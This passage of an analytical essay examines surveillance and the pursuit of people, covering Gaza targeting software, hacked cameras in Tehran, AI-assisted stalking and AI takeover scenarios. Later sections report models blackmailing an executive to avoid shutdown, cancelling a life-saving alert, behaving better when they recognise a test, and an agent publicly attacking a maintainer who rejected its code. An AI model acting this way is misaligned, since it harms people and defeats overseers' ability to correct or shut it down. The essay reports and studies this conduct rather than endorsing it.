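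Citizens can also use the same kinds of data to watch officials. In December 2020, Bellingcat and its media partners used phone and travel records, some of them bought on Russia's black market, to identify the state security officers who had followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. The journalists did this on a modest budget, even though the officers were professionals at following people in secret. But exposing officials doesn't by itself give citizens power over them. Russia prosecuted none of the officers, imprisoned Navalny when he came home, and announced his death in prison in February 2024.

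Courts can do more where governments obey them. *Chatrie* made one kind of location search subject to the Fourth Amendment, but the judgment in Glukhin's favour was unlikely to change anything in Moscow. Legal limits therefore work best in countries where repression is least likely, and they are most useful if they stop a government from building the whole system, which a more repressive successor could then use.

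### Surveillance to prevent a catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, conversely, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that too little surveillance could be fatal. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, deterrence and ordinary policing would fail.

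Bostrom argues that surviving such a discovery could require preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out a destructive plan. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software scans for suspicious activity and alerts human officers. He thinks people who reject all such surveillance should consider what they would do if a black ball were discovered. He accepts that the system could support tyranny, and he doesn't claim that a black ball exists or recommend building the system now.

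Even a very accurate surveillance system would miss some attackers and flag many innocent people. If one person in 10 million were planning an attack, there would be about 800 in a world of 8 billion. A system that caught 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, and in Bostrom's scenario one attacker is enough to end civilisation. If the system wrongly flagged only one person in 100,000, it would also flag 80,000 innocent people. Briefly inspecting 80,000 homes might be justified to prevent the end of civilisation, but it would be a terrible intrusion if officials were wrong about the danger.

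A common reply is to monitor dangerous materials instead of people. Companies that make DNA to order can check requests for the genes of dangerous viruses without listening to anyone's conversations. This works only if the catastrophic technology requires something scarce. Surveillance could also be designed to reveal less. A sniffer dog at an airport indicates whether a bag contains explosives but not what else is in it, and software could in principle report a specific threat and discard everything else. However, the people who control the software would have to be unable to widen the search, which is hard to guarantee for decades.

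Caplan's argument is a more serious objection. Bostrom thinks the world may also need much stronger global governance, and universal surveillance under a single authority is close to what Caplan fears most. A permanent tyranny would also be a catastrophe, so anyone who accepts both arguments has to compare its probability with that of the catastrophe surveillance is meant to prevent, and nobody can estimate either well.

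### Companies that refuse surveillance work

If governments need fewer analysts and informers, the companies that supply the software gain more of the power to refuse. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of theirs to US police. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But US police bought face recognition from other companies, and *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

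The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department raised the harder question of whether a government may punish a company that refuses its demands. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

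On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The label normally excludes suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label.

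The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic, which had prohibited that use, answered that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey the law does not protect people from surveillance the law allows. For example, *Chatrie* left open whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data.

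The stronger argument for the department is that the government should decide which lawful operations to carry out, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute says a company can decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A company's refusal may protect the public in one case and obstruct a legitimate policy in another. The civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) supported Anthropic in court with a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

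Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. It accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on a claim, since dropped, that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them.

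On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude under a separate procurement law. The majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes the same judges as writing in April that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the decision.

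On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by late November.

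Even a complete victory for Anthropic would give people only limited protection. The California court found that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic can't enforce them technically and can't directly see how the department uses Claude. Hegseth also told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and the same terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

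## Scenarios in which AI systems or their controllers pursue people

The best-documented uses of AI to pursue people come from recent wars in Gaza and Iran. In a pursuit, the pursuer chooses a target, identifies the person, locates them, reaches them and acts, and keeps looking if any of this fails. Software can be very good at one of these steps and useless at the next, but scenarios about AI often treat them as a single ability.

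| Step | Evidence | What scenarios tend to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Disputed accounts of Israeli software that scored Gaza's residents; tests in which models threatened an executive | An AI system would single people out without a human's orders |
| Identify | Experiments in which agents named forum users for $1 to $4 each | The target has left public traces |
| Locate | Police cameras, purchased phone data, hacked street cameras | The pursuer can get recent data |
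| Reach | Police, soldiers and aircraft | Machines can do this without people |
| Act | Arrests and air strikes; for extortion, a message | The act has the effect the pursuer wants |
| Keep looking | Manhunts that lasted decades | Somebody keeps paying, and the target still matters |

If a pursuer has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the first five steps, and the steps are independent, the whole pursuit succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent. But repetition doesn't help a pursuer who can't do one of the steps at all, such as a blackmailer with no way to contact the victim.

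### Choosing targets in Gaza

Lavender is a system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI during the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war, and that the army let officers adopt its lists without checking the reasons. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that about 10 per cent of the marks were errors.

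One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days, while spending an hour on each would take more than 18 years. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. That is about one in 600 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million residents, which would count as a low false-positive rate in a laboratory.

In the interview *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain that Lavender gives every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to have links to an armed group. The army can set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. They say the scores come from positive-unlabelled learning, which starts with a few confirmed militants and looks for people whose phone, payment, movement and family data resemble theirs.

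The army hasn't published its method, but a common version of this technique estimates

P(militant | data) = P(on the confirmed list | data) / *c*

where *c* is the share of all militants who are on the confirmed list. Suppose that 2 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on the list. If the list covers half of all militants, someone with that pattern has a 4 per cent chance of being one. If it covers a tenth, the chance is 20 per cent. Nobody knows *c* for a secret organisation. The formula also assumes that the confirmed militants are a random sample of all militants, when they are probably the ones who were easiest to detect.

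The Israeli army (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In a longer statement, the IDF objected that the media reports rely on unidentified sources, and described claims that the software selects targets autonomously as "completely false".

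Part of this dispute is about words. Abraham's sources agree with the army that a person approved each strike, but disagree about how much that person checked. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets at scale. The army's claim that it uses no predictive system is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

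Later work has added more testimony and legal analysis than technical evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by the legal researcher Emelie Andersin, cites insiders who said the army loosened its definition of a Hamas operative, so that the system picked out police and civil defence workers. If so, the 10 per cent error rate would be higher under a stricter definition. Abraham and Szor's film *‘NAZA’* (2026) presents testimony from people who took part in the killing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, anonymous officers allege in the film that the army built civilian deaths into its targeting decisions.

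It is uncertain how much the software changed the war. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, notes that the air force had struck 1,500 targets after two days, when the army said it was short of approved ones. By day 35 it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. He argues that AI made killing on this scale possible, but he quotes Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu telling the chief of staff, "I don't care about targets", and demanding that he bring down buildings. A leader with that attitude might have ordered much of the same bombing without the software. AI probably made more difference to the strikes on thousands of junior suspects, because analysts could hardly have picked them out one by one in a few weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise concludes that the tools served speed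 more than accuracy.

### Locating people in Gaza and Tehran

A second Israeli tool, called "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of marked people and alerts operators when they enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but couldn't confirm how it works. The group warns that tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track a person, especially in a war, when people often change numbers or devices. A strike based on a phone's location may therefore kill someone other than the target.

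Changing phones can also attract suspicion. In a 2021 book, the head of Unit 8200 described a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, repeatedly changing phones or addresses could raise someone's score in such a system. Both fugitives and families who keep moving to escape bombing do this.

People without working phones would be harder to target individually, but they might also be missing from an army's count of the people a strike could kill. The Israeli army monitored the evacuation of northern Gaza by tracking more than a million phones across 620 blocks of territory. Human Rights Watch points out that power cuts and damaged networks made this data less reliable, and that commanders could wrongly conclude that few civilians remained in a block.

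Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had a state to protect him. ABC15 reports that Israel's defence minister said Israel had no opportunity to target him during the war of June 2025, because he had probably gone into underground bunkers and stopped communicating. An air strike killed him in his compound in Tehran on 28 February 2026. Israeli officials believe he felt less vulnerable in daylight.

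*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) draws on interviews with two anonymous people with knowledge of the operation. One said Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound, and algorithms helped work out their addresses, their routes to work and whom they guarded. Michigan Public (2026) cites a senior Israeli defence official who also credited the cameras with locating Khamenei.

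ABC15 describes a system that combined the camera footage with intercepted communications, satellite images and informers' reports to produce a 14-digit map coordinate, which people then had to validate. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that such operations also depend on undercover agents and bugged conversations. Outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed, and Israeli officials have reasons to make their technology sound formidable.

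Scores of other senior Iranian officials have been killed since Khamenei's death, according to Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. Iran had responded to protests by installing tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran to watch dissidents, and these cameras also exposed the people who ordered them.

### Being found and being caught

A location starts to go out of date as soon as the pursuer gets it. If someone walks away at 4 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, the area the pursuer has to search grows with the square of the delay.

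| Delay before the pursuer arrives | Distance the person could have gone | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.33 km | 0.35 km² |
| 30 minutes | 2 km | 13 km² |
| 2 hours | 8 km | 201 km² |

That delay helped Tom Phillips stay free in the New Zealand bush after hidden cameras had recorded him. An armed aircraft already overhead can cut the delay to minutes, leaving the target little time to escape. Its crew can also attack the target instead of making an arrest.

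That speed also removes a chance to correct mistakes. An officer in London can ask a man for identification before arresting him. Andersin cites whistleblowers who said that face recognition at Gaza's checkpoints had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants, which led to wrongful arrests and interrogations. Those civilians could at least show that they were somebody else, which a person targeted in an air strike can't do.

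A strike on a correctly matched target can still kill bystanders. Abraham's sources said the army usually struck marked men at home at night, with their families present, because the men were easier to locate there. The IDF denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says it doesn't strike when it expects excessive harm to civilians.

### Stalkers and extortionists

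A private pursuer has no aircraft or hacked traffic cameras. In the clearest criminal cases so far, AI was more useful for frightening or harming the victim than for finding her.

James Florence, a Massachusetts man, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stalking a university professor. He had set up chatbots that impersonated her, given them her home address and other personal details, and directed them to invite strangers to her house. He already knew who she was and where she lived. The chatbots helped him act on that information by holding sexual conversations with men in her name, and some of the men drove to her home.

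In December 2025, US prosecutors charged Brett Dadig with stalking more than ten women in several states. According to the indictment, he described ChatGPT as his therapist and best friend, and its answers encouraged him to continue. Here, too, the evidence concerns his persistence, not his ability to find people.

Criminal groups gain more from cheap AI labour because they have many possible victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. The agent wrote the ransom notes and helped set the demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal targeted organisations, but the stolen files contained individuals' personal data.

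Some extortion doesn't require locating anyone. In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were altering photographs from social media to fake evidence of a kidnapping, then demanding ransom from the supposed hostage's relatives. Hiding an address would not prevent this, but keeping photographs and family connections private might.

A test by the news site Futurism provides some evidence about whether chatbots can locate people. In December 2025, its reporters gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned current home addresses for ten and outdated ones for seven. An outdated address can send an angry stranger to the current resident's door. Rival chatbots declined similar requests.

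None of these accounts describes an agent that found a person in hiding by itself. The evidence for that stage of the scenario comes from the experiments with forum users and Swiss volunteers, who weren't hiding. The criminal cases are also a biased sample, because Florence and Dadig drew attention to themselves. A stalker who used an agent to learn a former partner's new address, and then quietly watched the house, might never appear in court records. Thees and colleagues let their agents only read public sources, but warn that future agents could also use fake accounts or contact people by email or telephone.

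### Models that use personal information against someone

An AI system could also pursue someone against its developers' wishes. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested a small part of that scenario on 16 models from several companies. In the main experiment, the model managed email for a fictional company and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. It learned from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

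Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. Explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate in one test from 96 to 37 per cent. In a more extreme experiment, most of the models at least sometimes cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room.

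The experiments were highly artificial. Anthropic put the secret and the threat next to each other in a short series of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

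The test also left out most of the steps in pursuing someone. Johnson's name, secret and email address were all in the inbox, so the model didn't have to identify or locate anyone, and it could threaten him by email without physical contact. The results are evidence that models could treat a person as an obstacle and act against him, but not that they could find someone who was hiding.

Anthropic reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has used blackmail in this evaluation. This is progress, but the test had become famous, and models had become better at recognising tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with test recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

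A real incident followed in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then searched for information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy. The agent's anonymous operator later said nobody had told it to write the post, but outsiders can't confirm this. Shambaugh worked under his own name, so the agent had no trouble identifying him, and it didn't need to do anything more to attack him after it published the post.

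### Takeover scenarios and scattered survivors

In published AI takeover scenarios, the search for individuals is usually a minor detail. In one ending of *AI 2027*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), an AI system secretly spreads biological weapons and then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers. The scenario doesn't explain how the drones find them.

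By a rough calculation, 10,000 drones flying continuously, each searching 10 square kilometres an hour, could cover the Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land in 62 days. But one pass isn't enough, as the drone searches for Phillips showed. If each pass had a 10 per cent chance of detecting a hidden camp, finding 99 per cent of camps would take 44 passes, or about seven and a half years. A larger fleet or better sensors would shorten the search, while people hiding in caves or submarines could lengthen it.

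All this assumes a pursuer that can build, fuel and repair thousands of drones after most people are dead. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the research institute RAND, concluded that causing human extinction would be extremely hard for an AI system, but could not rule it out. Among other things, the system would have to control enough physical equipment to keep operating without human maintenance.

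Scattered survivors could matter because humanity might recover from a very small population. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and the economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a refuge with about 100 people might be enough to restart the human population. An attacker that wanted extinction would therefore have to find almost every isolated group. If the AI system later broke down, the remaining groups could rebuild the population.

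The opposing view is that survivors without industry could not stop a system that had already defeated humanity, so it could search for them slowly or ignore them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system could kill people by using the resources they need to live. Hiding in a remote camp would not protect people if the system's activities changed the climate. Other scenarios involve no hunt. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes people gradually losing control of institutions run by AI systems. Someone living undetected in a forest would have no more influence over those institutions than anyone else.

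Hiding seems most useful if a takeover is incomplete or temporary, because survivors then need only outlast it. Hiding from a system with lasting control of the world's industry mostly delays being found.

Finding particular people could matter much more before a takeover succeeds than after. A system trying to avoid shutdown would have most reason to pursue the engineers, officials and executives who could shut it down, as in Anthropic's test. They are also among the easiest people to find, since many are named on their employers' websites and have to go to work.

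### Refusals, monitoring and access to data

AI companies can train models to refuse requests to find private people. Refusals deter casual users, and the difference between Grok and its rivals in Futurism's test suggests that whether a model refuses depends partly on its company's choices. But refusals are less effective against a search split into ordinary-looking tasks, like the one Lermen and colleagues built. A model that refused every request to look someone up also could not help a journalist find a source or a person find a lost relative.

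Monitoring has caught some criminals. Anthropic detected the man behind the data thefts and banned his accounts, but only after he had attacked at least 17 organisations. Providers can also see patterns across many requests, such as one customer looking up hundreds of home addresses.

Neither method works on an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own computer, where no provider receives a record of what they ask. Thees and colleagues expect, though they didn't test it, that models with 30 to 65 billion parameters could handle the structured parts of their location search on ordinary hardware, which would lower the cost and remove the provider's logs.

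A pursuer with a private model still needs data about the target. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit how fast users can collect posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk downloads. These measures work whichever model the pursuer uses, but they don't protect data that somebody has already copied. A government may be able to buy or demand the data it needs, and poorly secured devices can supply more. A security engineer told Kang and Mednick that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds around the world.

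The need for physical force is still a substantial obstacle for a lone criminal or an AI system without robots, but extortion and public humiliation don't require it. A pursuer can also get other people to use force by paying or deceiving them. For example, the men who drove to the professor's house thought she had invited them.
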